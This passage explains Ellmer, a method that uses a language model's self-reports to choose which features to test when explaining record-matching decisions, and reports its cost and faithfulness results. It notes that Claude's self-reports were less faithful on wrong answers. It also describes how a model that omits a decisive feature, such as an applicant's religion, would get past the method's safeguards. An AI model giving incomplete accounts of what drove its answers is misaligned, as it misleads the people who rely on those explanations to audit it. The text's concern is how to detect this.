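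This saves the most runs when the features are words. Deleting each word of an average pair of camera records takes about 459 runs. Deleting only five selected words would take six, plus three for the self-reports. Teofili and colleagues found that Ellmer used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the full methods, though they report only "up to an order of magnitude" (10 times) in their abstract.

Ellmer's explanations were nearly as good as those from the full methods. In the deletion test, the average areas for Ellmer with CERTA and for CERTA alone differed by about 0.01. Across all the tests, the full methods had a small but statistically significant advantage. Unlike Claude's self-reports, Ellmer's explanations were about equally faithful for right and wrong answers.

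The deletion test is less informative about words in long records. Its first step removes the top 10% of the words, or about 46 in an average pair of camera records. If Ellmer has scored only five words, most of the removed words are unscored, so the result is weak evidence of whether Ellmer found the right five.

If the model never names the decisive feature, Ellmer usually doesn't change it, so the feature gets no credit. The safeguards don't reliably prevent this. The threshold of 0.5 uses the model's own scores, so a model that confidently scores the wrong features will pass. Using three prompts helps when omissions are random, but a model may omit the same feature every time. Step 3 can also discard a decisive feature that the model named in response to only one prompt, as it would in the Nikon example if the answer had depended on the sensor in record A.

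Record matching is a favorable case because the deciding features are usually obvious, such as names and model numbers. Testing half the fields also leaves a good chance of including the right one even if the model chooses badly. A loan application that mentions the applicant's religion would be harder. The model might name income, debts and credit history in response to all three prompts, and Ellmer would then measure their effects accurately but leave out religion. The result could be more misleading than an ordinary self-report, because readers may trust scores that come from real tests. Researchers could find out how serious this problem is by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking how often Ellmer finds it. Anyone who narrows a search this way should also spot-check features the model didn't name.
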